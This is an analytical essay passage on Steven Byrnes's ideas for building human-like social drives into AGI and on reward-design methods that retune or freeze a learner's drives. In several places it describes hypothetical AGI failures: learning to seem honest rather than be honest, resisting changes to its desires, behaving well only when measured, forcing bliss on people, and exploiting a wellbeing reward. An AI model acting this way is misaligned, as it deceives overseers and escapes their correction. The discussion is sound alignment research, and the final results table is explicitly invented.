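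The optimist answers that pride doesn't need an audience. Some people care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and they can't brainwash either one into approving. Byrnes notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, although he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he is mainly afraid of failing to be honest and correct, because these qualities are part of how he sees himself. One reader replied that confidence in being right may include an expectation that others will eventually agree, which is hard to rule out by introspection.

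Experiments with dice fit both explanations. According to The Ethics Centre, people who roll a die in private, and have a reason to report a high number, cheat only a little. The psychologist Daniel Effron explains this kind of restraint by people's wish to feel virtuous as well as appear so. But in *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that even a faint resemblance to past occasions of getting caught can make a secret act feel bad. He compares this to the anxiety people feel when sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if they know it can't get out. *Endogenous alignment*, a 2026 essay that endorses Byrnes's line of research, attributes adults' self-control mostly to fear, shame and guilt, and adds that people sometimes hide their misdeeds instead of making amends.

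Repetition could help to separate pride from fear of exposure, which a single roll of a die can't do. Suppose a learner had thousands of chances to lie and nobody ever found out. As its estimate of the risk fell, its honesty should fade if it depended on that risk but last if it depended on pride.

Evidence from powerful people is thin. Byrnes's pessimist observes that people go off the rails when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble, though his power was never absolute. Approval can also stop restraining powerful people because, as Byrnes notes in *Social drives 2*, they can choose their company, and flattering company feels nice.

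Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the learner acquires it in the right way. Suppose an AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Hugh may value honesty, but every time he approved, the AGI had come across well. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across immediately affects Hugh's reaction.

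Byrnes prefers a path that starts from something the AGI already enjoys. If it hates confusion and loves understanding, it may come to admire people who think and speak clearly, and then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He would like such an AGI to study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds. He expects this plan to fail, but it is his favourite because he thinks the alternatives look worse.

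If imagined approval is rewarding, a learner can feel pride without an audience, but one with better control over its thoughts might imagine plenty of approval and do nothing to deserve it. Byrnes's pessimist mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, and the optimist dismisses this as uncommon. Most of Metoyer's grid-world learners failed at their task once a single button could satisfy all their needs, which is a reason to take the problem more seriously.

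The model in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* may even make the problem worse. In Byrnes's spider example, imagining a spider triggers the brain's predictor but doesn't correct it, because the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to real sights. If approval works the same way, imagined approval could go on feeling good for years even if no real person approved, and the learner's pride would last whether or not it was deserved.

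### The belief that other people feel as we do

Byrnes's preferred path to honesty depends on a link between one's own enthusiasm and other people's. *Social drives 2* describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches anyway, and then says he still doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. In 2025, Byrnes attributed this reaction to the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that others feel as one would oneself. The boy loves seeing the boss beaten, so he assumes the adult is pleased with him and finds the apparent approval rewarding.

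A drive that depends on a false belief is unlikely to survive in a capable learner. People can enjoy telling bored listeners what they have worked out because they model other minds inaccurately. A smart AGI would notice the boredom and might then lose that pleasure. Something similar seems to happen as children grow up. Byrnes thinks 16-year-olds generally respond more to what other people care about than 8-year-olds do, and spend less time sharing interests that nobody else has.

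In the 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes leans towards a different explanation, which he calls cross-talk between thoughts. The learner may think about an exciting subject and a listener at nearly the same moment, so that the excitement carries over into the steering system's assessment of the listener. This can happen even when the learner is right about the listener's feelings, so knowing the listener better wouldn't remove the pleasure. Byrnes is still quite uncertain about the details, but he thinks the question is very important and concrete enough to settle.

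Byrnes's own experience offers a little support. He writes in *Social drives 2* that he has a gut feeling that other people are as excited as he is by every detail of his technical posts, even though he knows they probably aren't. A proper test would track how one learner's predictions of other people's interest and its pleasure in sharing change over time. If the predictions became accurate and the pleasure held steady, the pleasure would not depend on overestimating that interest. If the pleasure shrank as the predictions improved, Byrnes's earlier explanation would look better, and the drive would be a poor choice for a more capable machine.

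Cross-talk might not last either. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes criticises Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally from how brains learn to predict reward. Byrnes answers that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are partly alike, such as tofu and feta. A learner that can tell tofu from feta might also learn to tell its own excitement from its listener's. To defend cross-talk, Byrnes needs to explain why experience would correct the first confusion but not the second. His idea that some predictors learn only at certain moments might explain this, but he hasn't yet spelled out how.

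USC Dornsife describes a psychology experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness was linked with rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that the brain promptly unlearns a desire that no longer predicts reward, unless the reward system itself has learned to respond to the new situation. Following participants for much longer would show whether their concern fades.

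*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* reaches the opposite conclusion about capability. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another in order to get along, and that this simulation tends to make it feel good to do what others want. An AI that became better at simulating people would then have most of what it needs to care about their preferences. Sociopaths are a difficulty for this hypothesis because, by Byrnes's account in *Social drives 2*, they appeal to other people's pity because it works, which requires some understanding of feelings they hardly share. If more accurate simulation reliably made learners kinder, even without a separate social reward, that would be evidence for the hypothesis and against Byrnes.

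### Forcing people to be happy

Sympathy Reward pushes a learner to make people feel good, whether or not they want its help. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says this can lead to acts such as slipping a perfect antidepressant into unhappy people's drinks, putting them into machines that simulate a pleasant life or, historically, giving them lobotomies. He thinks that people feel this pull but that their drive for approval usually outweighs it. Most people also have little power to act on it. A superintelligence driven only by sympathy might strap everyone to a table and drip heroin into their veins.

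Adding approval might only slow this down. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AGI that respects social norms but gradually shifts them, without intending to, until forced bliss becomes acceptable. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, because a learner blocked from one route to its goal takes the closest one still open. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives needn't be especially human-like, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to go rogue. He admits that this doesn't answer the worry about unblocked strategies.

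The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice where the norms were heading and object. He also argues that sympathy would override every other motive if it were strong enough and have no effect if it were weak enough. So there should be a range of strengths in between at which it matters without taking over, but nobody knows where that range lies.

The range may also move as the AGI becomes more powerful. In an invented example, an AGI can help someone in an ordinary way, which raises the person's pleasure by 1, or force bliss on them, which raises it by *B*. Both take effort that costs the AGI 0.5, and forcing bliss costs it another 10 in real or imagined disapproval. Let *w* be the weight of sympathy in its internal reward. The AGI prefers ordinary help to doing nothing when *w* is above 0.5, and prefers forced bliss to ordinary help when

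$$wB - 10 > w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{10}{B-1}$$

| Pleasure that the AGI can force on someone (*B*) | Weights at which it helps but doesn't force bliss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 11 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 21 or more | None |

A weight of 2 would be safe in the weakest of these machines and disastrous in the others. A range of safe weights remains only if disapproval grows along with the available bliss. It might, since people object more strongly to worse violations, but the optimist's argument from the extremes doesn't guarantee it.

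The example also assumes that the AGI adds the two rewards. Byrnes's optimist hopes that an AGI with pride would think of its life as a story, and would find both treating people well now and steering them towards a good future appealing parts of it. The pessimist objects that the two will sometimes conflict, and that the plan doesn't specify which the AGI would choose.

In this case the human limit is the range of actions available. Researchers could test the optimist's argument in a simulated world by varying both the strength of sympathy and the learner's power. If the range of safe strengths stayed the same as power increased, that would support his argument. If the range shifted or disappeared, programmers would have to retune the drive with every upgrade or find another safeguard. People rarely force bliss on one another, but this is weaker evidence because hardly anyone has had the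 means to do so.

### Deciding who counts as a person

Sympathy protects only those whom the learner sees as people, or as enough like people. Byrnes thinks the innate detectors for faces, voices and the like reliably lead humans to include their families and exclude bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between, and some people care about the feelings of flies. An AGI that drew the line too narrowly might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, while one that drew it too widely might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that could have gone to people. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, as a real-life example of drawing it too widely.

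Who or what a person sympathizes with can also change. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may read a blog post, or see admired friends start to care about bees, and begin to care too. People can also stop caring, and sympathy itself gives them a motive, because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about. They can end the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as really doing fine.

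Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He thinks anxiety partly forces their attention back, and wanting approval helps because others admire compassion. So people may stay sympathetic partly because they have limited control over their attention. An AGI that could direct its attention more precisely, or edit its own code, might be better at avoiding the discomfort of sympathy.

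Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine learning to build detectors for human faces and speech, and rewarding the AGI a little for paying attention to people. He would exclude animals from the detectors, since the AGI could still treat them well to the extent that people want it to. Programmers could also choose whose approval the AGI seeks. Better detectors would give the AGI a more accurate start, but it would still have a motive to look away, and what it counts as a person could still change once it has learned far more about the world.

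A reader of the *Notes* described a less obvious failure, in which the AGI recognises everyone as a person but gives distant people very little weight. If its concern fell with the square of distance, geographical or ideological, someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much, or a ten-thousandth if it fell with the fourth power. Such an AGI might put one country's security above almost everything else.

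Programmers could check for such changes by measuring the signal the steering system uses to detect when the AGI is thinking of a person. If the signal weakened for people whose suffering was hard to relieve, even though the AGI could still identify them, that would suggest it was learning to avoid thinking about them. A signal that stayed strong for these people, even as the AGI's understanding of the world changed, would count in favour of the plan.

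### Gut reactions that keep learning

If the signal weakened, the programmers would have to decide whether to retrain it. Byrnes calls the general problem the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose some source, such as a panel of human judges, labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. The AGI learns gut reactions from these labels, and the reactions influence what it wants to do.

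If the reactions keep learning from the labels, they will also learn any errors in them. As the AGI invents new technologies, it will reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. For example, judges who can't tell a true argument from a merely persuasive one will label both as honest, and the AGI will come to feel good about persuasive arguments whether or not they are true. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

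If training stops updating the AGI's reactions, its ideas will still keep changing. For example, a reaction it learned towards people may not extend sensibly to copies of human minds running on computers. Byrnes thinks rigorous philosophical thinking could disrupt the AGI's concepts in this way even without new technology. Elsewhere, he calls training the reactions too much "over-sculpting" and training them too little "under-sculpting".

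The dilemma affects the earlier replies too. Byrnes's pessimist suspects that it is why human pride needs at least occasional contact with people who might catch a lie. It also complicates the method Byrnes tentatively favours for building sympathy. The AGI would watch many hours of video of people and form its own concepts of human emotions. The programmers would then find those concepts inside the AGI and label them for the reward system. But the AGI would keep learning, so its concepts could change after the programmers labelled them.

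For a while, Byrnes switched back and forth between the two options because of the faults in each. He now accepts that both have serious faults, and points out that human societies would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible. He leans towards letting the reactions keep learning, as they do in people, and trusts an AGI with foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This works only if the AGI has good values by the time it can protect them. If it has already come to enjoy persuasion more than honesty, it will use the same foresight to keep that preference.

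## Adjusting or freezing a drive as the learner improves

Once an AGI protects its own preferences, its programmers may be unable to correct a drive that no longer suits it. Simpler learners can't resist correction, so a designer can keep adjusting the reward as the learner improves, or limit how much a drive can lower the objective score. Both methods need a score that stays accurate as the learner grows. Without one, programmers could stop the learner's desires from changing, but those desires may then fail in new situations.

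### Adjusting the reward during a life

The first reward searches ran each candidate for at least one whole life and kept the winner fixed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), described a way to improve the reward within a single life. A planner turns any reward into choices, so they treated the weights of the reward, η, as settings of the learner's behaviour. After each action *a*, their method makes two updates:

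$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \frac{\nabla_\eta\, \mu(a)}{\mu(a)}, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\, r_O\, z$$

Here μ(*a*) is the learner's probability of choosing the action it took, *r*<sub>O</sub> is the objective reward that followed, and α and β are fixed numbers. The fraction gives the change in the weights that would have made the action more likely, and *z* is a fading record of these changes. When the learner eats a worm, the weights move in the recorded direction, so the actions that led to the meal become more likely.

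Sorg and colleagues tested the method on the bird in three corridors, starting from the objective reward. Adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth from 0 to 5. At depth 6 the bird could already plan its way to any worm, and the adjustments brought no benefit. (This planner counts its steps differently from the earlier one, which needed a depth of 8.)

In another test, the bird had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the bird eventually foraged as well as possible, because the reward came to cancel the errors in the model. Sorg and colleagues prove that a suitable reward always exists if it can take a separate value for every action *a* in every situation *o*. Let *C*(*o*, *a*) be any scores that would make the bird act well. An unlimited planner with model *T* arrives at exactly those scores if its reward is

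$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

The subtracted term is the future value that the model predicts, right or wrong, so the reward suits only that model. If a designer corrected the model and kept the reward, the subtraction would no longer match the model's predictions, and the bird might forage badly until further updates repaired the reward. Sorg and colleagues never upgraded a bird during its life, so their results don't show how long the repair would take.

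Their method needs a planner. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to learners that adjust a policy directly from experience. The policy has settings θ, and the learner adds a bonus with settings η to the objective reward. Each round consists of two nested updates:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J_I(\theta)$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta'} J_O(\theta')\; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

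*J*<sub>I</sub> is the expected internal return, which includes the bonus, and *J*<sub>O</sub> is the expected objective return. The first line is ordinary learning. The second line multiplies the policy's effect on the objective return by the bonus's effect on the policy.

For example, suppose that raising the bonus for jumping by 1 would raise a game character's tendency to jump by 0.01, and that raising this tendency by 1 would add 500 points. Raising the bonus by 1 would then add 0.01 × 500 = 5 points, so the update increases the bonus. If the character reaches a level where jumping loses points, the same rule reduces the bonus.

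A standard learner scored higher with the learned bonus than without it in all 15 Atari games tested. But Zheng and colleagues tuned the weight of the bonus for each game and left the learner without the bonus at its default settings, so the comparison favours the bonus. They also tested the bonus on five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, without tuning for each robot. The bonus helped four of them and made the fifth, Ant, worse.

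Neither method can learn anything while the objective reward is zero. In the version of the boxes experiment where food appeared only halfway through life, both would have left the intrinsic reward unchanged for the first 10,000 steps, so the learner would not have acquired the useful drive to open boxes in time. A search over whole lives could find that drive because it also counted the food eaten later.

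### A new reward for each stage of training

Language models now train in similar nested loops. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write reward formulas for a larger one. Their system, DERL, builds each formula from predefined measures. For tasks with many steps, these are whether the learner succeeded and how well its actions matched their stated purposes in the early, middle and late parts of the attempt.

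The small model writes eight formulas at a time. Each formula trains its own copy of the larger model, and the small model's reward for a formula is that copy's success rate on tasks set aside for the purpose. If φ is a formula and θ\*(φ) the policy that results from training with it, the inner loop maximises the reward from φ, and the outer loop maximises

$$J_{out} = \mathbb{E}_\phi\,[\,\text{success rate of } \theta^*(\phi)\,]$$

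One version of DERL looks for a single formula to use throughout training. Another picks a new formula for each stage and starts each stage with the best learner from the previous one. In the final test, a fresh learner trains on the chosen formulas in the same order. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

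| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Equal mix of ingredients | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| One formula throughout | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| New formula for each stage | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

In ScienceWorld, changing the formula doubled the success rate on familiar tasks but hardly helped on new kinds of task. The pattern was reversed in ALFWorld. Cheng and colleagues did not report a direct test of a carried-over reward, in which a learner keeps its first-stage formula for the later stages. The two versions also searched in different ways, so the change of formula may not explain the whole difference between them.

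The search can correct a bad ingredient. In a mathematics task, Cheng and colleagues reversed one ingredient so that it penalised correctly formatted answers, and the small model learned to give it a negative weight. The search is worse at choosing between formulas that both work. When the search wrote the same formula three times in one round, the three copies of the larger model scored 87.5%, 87.9% and 89.3%, so small differences in score may reflect only chance.

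The search also takes a lot of computation. Searching for a single formula to use throughout training took between 40 and 128 training runs. Choosing a new formula for each stage used as much computation as eight full runs, because each candidate trained for only one stage.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, start from a designer's suggestions for extra rewards. Their outer loop sets the weight of each suggestion and can reduce a harmful one's weight to zero. It also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, because these give the learner immediate feedback on whether an action was good. The resulting reward suits a short-sighted learner, so a designer who later raised the discount factor would need to run the outer loop again.

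### Limiting what a drive may cost

A designer can also leave the drive as it is and restrict its influence. Chen and colleagues, whose small map tempted curious learners into a corridor of moving dots, proposed a rule that a bonus must not reduce the task reward. Let *J*<sub>O</sub>(π) be the objective return of a policy π, and *J*<sub>O+B</sub>(π) its return with the bonus included. The learner has to solve

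$$\max_\pi J_{O+B}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_O(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_O(\pi')$$

Among the policies that do best at the task, it should choose the one with the largest bonus. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the task reward alone and use it as the standard. A multiplier λ then sets the balance. The main policy learns from the reward (1 + λ)*r*<sub>O</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>, and λ changes according to

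$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \beta\,[\,J_O(\pi_{main}) - J_O(\pi_{task})\,]$$

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.05, the main policy scores 80 and the task-only policy scores 100. Then λ rises to 2, and the weight on the task rises from 2 to 3. If the main policy scores higher than the task-only policy, λ falls and the bonus has more influence. The two policies train together, so the task-only policy, which serves as the standard, improves along with the learner.

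On 61 Atari games, a learner with this rule had a 65% chance of outscoring one with the task reward alone, compared with 49% for a learner with the same curiosity bonus at a fixed weight. It had a 59% chance of outscoring a learner whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games λ rose during training, so curiosity mattered less as the learner improved. In the shooting game Carnival, however, λ fell late in training, which gave curiosity more weight, and the score jumped. A fixed schedule would have reduced curiosity at that point, when the learner needed more of it.

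The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues tried a different curiosity bonus without changing the other settings. The task-only policy may also be a poor baseline. For example, if neither policy has learned that fish are worth more than worms, the two score the same and λ does not change.

### When nobody can keep score

All these methods require someone to measure the objective while the learner improves. Atari games supply a score, and ALFWorld reports whether the learner has finished a chore. But Zheng and colleagues mention that human satisfaction is hard to define as a reward, and nobody has a score for kindness that would stay accurate in an AGI.

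Programmers could use a stand-in, such as ratings from the people an AGI talks to. Suppose the AGI has a drive for honesty, but people rate honest answers 7 out of 10 on average and flattering ones 9. Under the nested updates of Zheng and colleagues, the outer loop weakens the honesty drive because it lowers the measured objective. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, the ratings serve as the task reward and honesty as the bonus, so the multiplier rises until honesty no longer lowers the AGI's ratings. Both methods, working as designed, would remove the drive that the programmers most wanted to keep.

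If the score that the outer loop uses to adjust the internal reward is a flawed stand-in for the real goal, the problem has moved from the reward to the score. A stand-in that works for a weak learner may also fail for a stronger one, as one did in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid simulation. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes challenges readers to write down any reward for supporting human wellbeing and offers to explain how an AI could exploit it. For instance, if the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the AI could force or alter people to show more signs of happiness and fewer signs of distress.

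### Freezing the learner's desires

If programmers can't measure kindness well enough to keep tuning it, they might try to preserve whatever kindness the AGI already has. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have two learning processes. One improves its knowledge of the world, and the other adjusts its desires so that they predict its built-in reward more accurately. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's knowledge, while enjoying a new activity gives them a desire to do it again. An AGI would have to keep learning about the world to be useful, but programmers could stop or limit changes to its desires.

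The bird in the three corridors consults its reward directly when it plans. A brain-like AGI would instead judge a plan by its learned desires, which may disagree with the reward. Byrnes illustrates this in *Reward Function Design* (2025) with people who have never taken a highly addictive drug. The drug would give them a large reward and make them want more. They foresee this and stay away, so the reward never changes what they want. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward to match their desires.

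Foresight can therefore keep a learner away from the behaviour with the highest reward. A less far-sighted person might try the drug. The earlier calculation assumed that a bird with full memory would seek the most internal reward. A learner that instead judged plans by its present desires might foresee that the 45-step round would change those desires, and so never try it.

Avoiding a drug seems wise because we sympathise with the person's present desires, but programmers would have less sympathy for an AGI that avoided every experience that might correct a bad desire. Byrnes expects an AGI with long-term goals to resist changes to its desires by default, just as someone years into a nuclear disarmament project would refuse a meditation course that left them content with the world as it is. He doesn't think resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as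 they age. But an AGI that did resist could also defeat the tuning methods by behaving well whenever the outer loop was measuring it.

Freezing an AGI's desires raises the same dilemma that Byrnes sees in gut reactions. If the reward shapes the desires too much, which is called over-sculpting, they come to fit even the reward's errors. An AGI rewarded for positive feedback might then kidnap people's families to get it.

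With under-sculpting, the result depends on which desires the AGI acquired first, and perhaps on chance in training. The desires may also be unclear in situations new to the AGI. Suppose programmers fix a desire for "human flourishing", and a new technology then separates things that people had always counted together as flourishing. A person could consider the new case and notice how their social instincts respond. An AGI without those instincts might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option, or develop new concepts that it doesn't care about.

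A reader of the essay doubts that an AGI would be so helpless, because models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection and argues that strange technologies are not really new to language models, whose training text includes a lot of science fiction, whereas the modern world would have been truly new to an ancient Egyptian. People also disagree about how badly frozen desires would fail. Byrnes expects blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

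Freezing the desires after a fixed time probably wouldn't solve the dilemma. In ordinary statistics, stopping early helps because a model tends to learn the true pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that the right desires would likewise develop first. He expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

Human compassion suggests a more selective approach. On Byrnes's account, the brain learns to recognise people while they are physically present and stops updating this ability when they are absent. Most people therefore don't gradually learn that they can harm absent friends without consequences for themselves. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he overstated the connection between freezing and kindness. Freezing alone produces things like phobias, which can last for years because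 nothing corrects them. Compassion also needs a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy. If so, programmers could use freezing to protect a good desire but not to create one.

### A direct test

To test how social drives carry over between learners of different strengths, researchers could use the game Cleanup, in which cleaning the water benefits the whole group. They would build a weak, a middling and a strong learner that differ in one respect, such as planning depth. They would then search for the best internal reward for each learner from the same candidates, including pleasure at other players' success. Finally, they would run every reward in every learner and record the objective score and how often the players cleaned.

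The table shows invented results for one possible outcome, where the objective is the group's total apples. Each entry gives apples, then cleaning actions, per 100 steps.

| Internal reward | Weak learner | Middling learner | Strong learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the weak learner | 40, 8 | 55, 8 | 50, 12 |
| Tuned for the middling learner | 35, 5 | 60, 6 | 75, 7 |
| Tuned for the strong learner | 20, 1 | 50, 3 | 90, 6 |
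| Objective reward alone | 15, 0 | 45, 2 | 90, 6 |

Here the strong learner doesn't need a social drive, since it does equally well with the objective reward alone. With the weak learner's reward, it cleans twice as often as it should and gathers fewer apples than the middling learner does with the same reward. A researcher who measured only cleaning would think this reward was working better than before.

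Other explanations of the drive predict other results for the strong learner:

| What the drive does | Weight of the drive in a new search | Objective score with the weak learner's reward | Prosocial behaviour with the weak learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up for a weakness, then fades | Near zero | As high as with a new reward | As common as with a new reward |
| Makes up for a weakness but persists | Near zero | Lower than with a new reward | More common than is useful |
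| Serves a purpose that outlasts the weakness | About the same | As high as with a new reward | About the same |
| Has a shortcut that only the strong learner finds | Lower | Much lower than with a new reward | Rare, or useless to others |

The researchers should repeat the test with each player's own apples as the objective. A new search might then drop the drive, even though the old version of the drive still made the players help one another. The repeated test could also check the hypothesis that learners become kinder as they get better at simulating others. If that is right, strong learners should help more than weak ones even when they are rewarded only for their own apples. Byrnes's account predicts that they would help only when helping got them more apples.

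The researchers could test Byrnes's dilemma by giving the learners a separate record of learned desires, upgrading the learners partway through life, and freezing the record in half of them. If over-sculpting is the main danger, the unfrozen learners should drift towards any shortcut in the old reward. The frozen learners should vary widely between runs and do badly when the game changes if the main danger is under-sculpting. Each combination would need many runs, since even identical formulas gave slightly different scores in DERL.

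A good result would still be weak evidence about AGI. The researchers would have an exact score for the objective, and the players would receive the others' success as a number, whereas an AGI would have to infer whether people were happy. No player could deceive the researchers, reconsider what counts as a person or deliberately protect its desires from change. Testing only three strengths of learner might also miss a sudden change at a fourth. A bad result would be more informative, because a drive that failed after a small improvement in planning would be a poor choice for a machine that improved in every respect at once.
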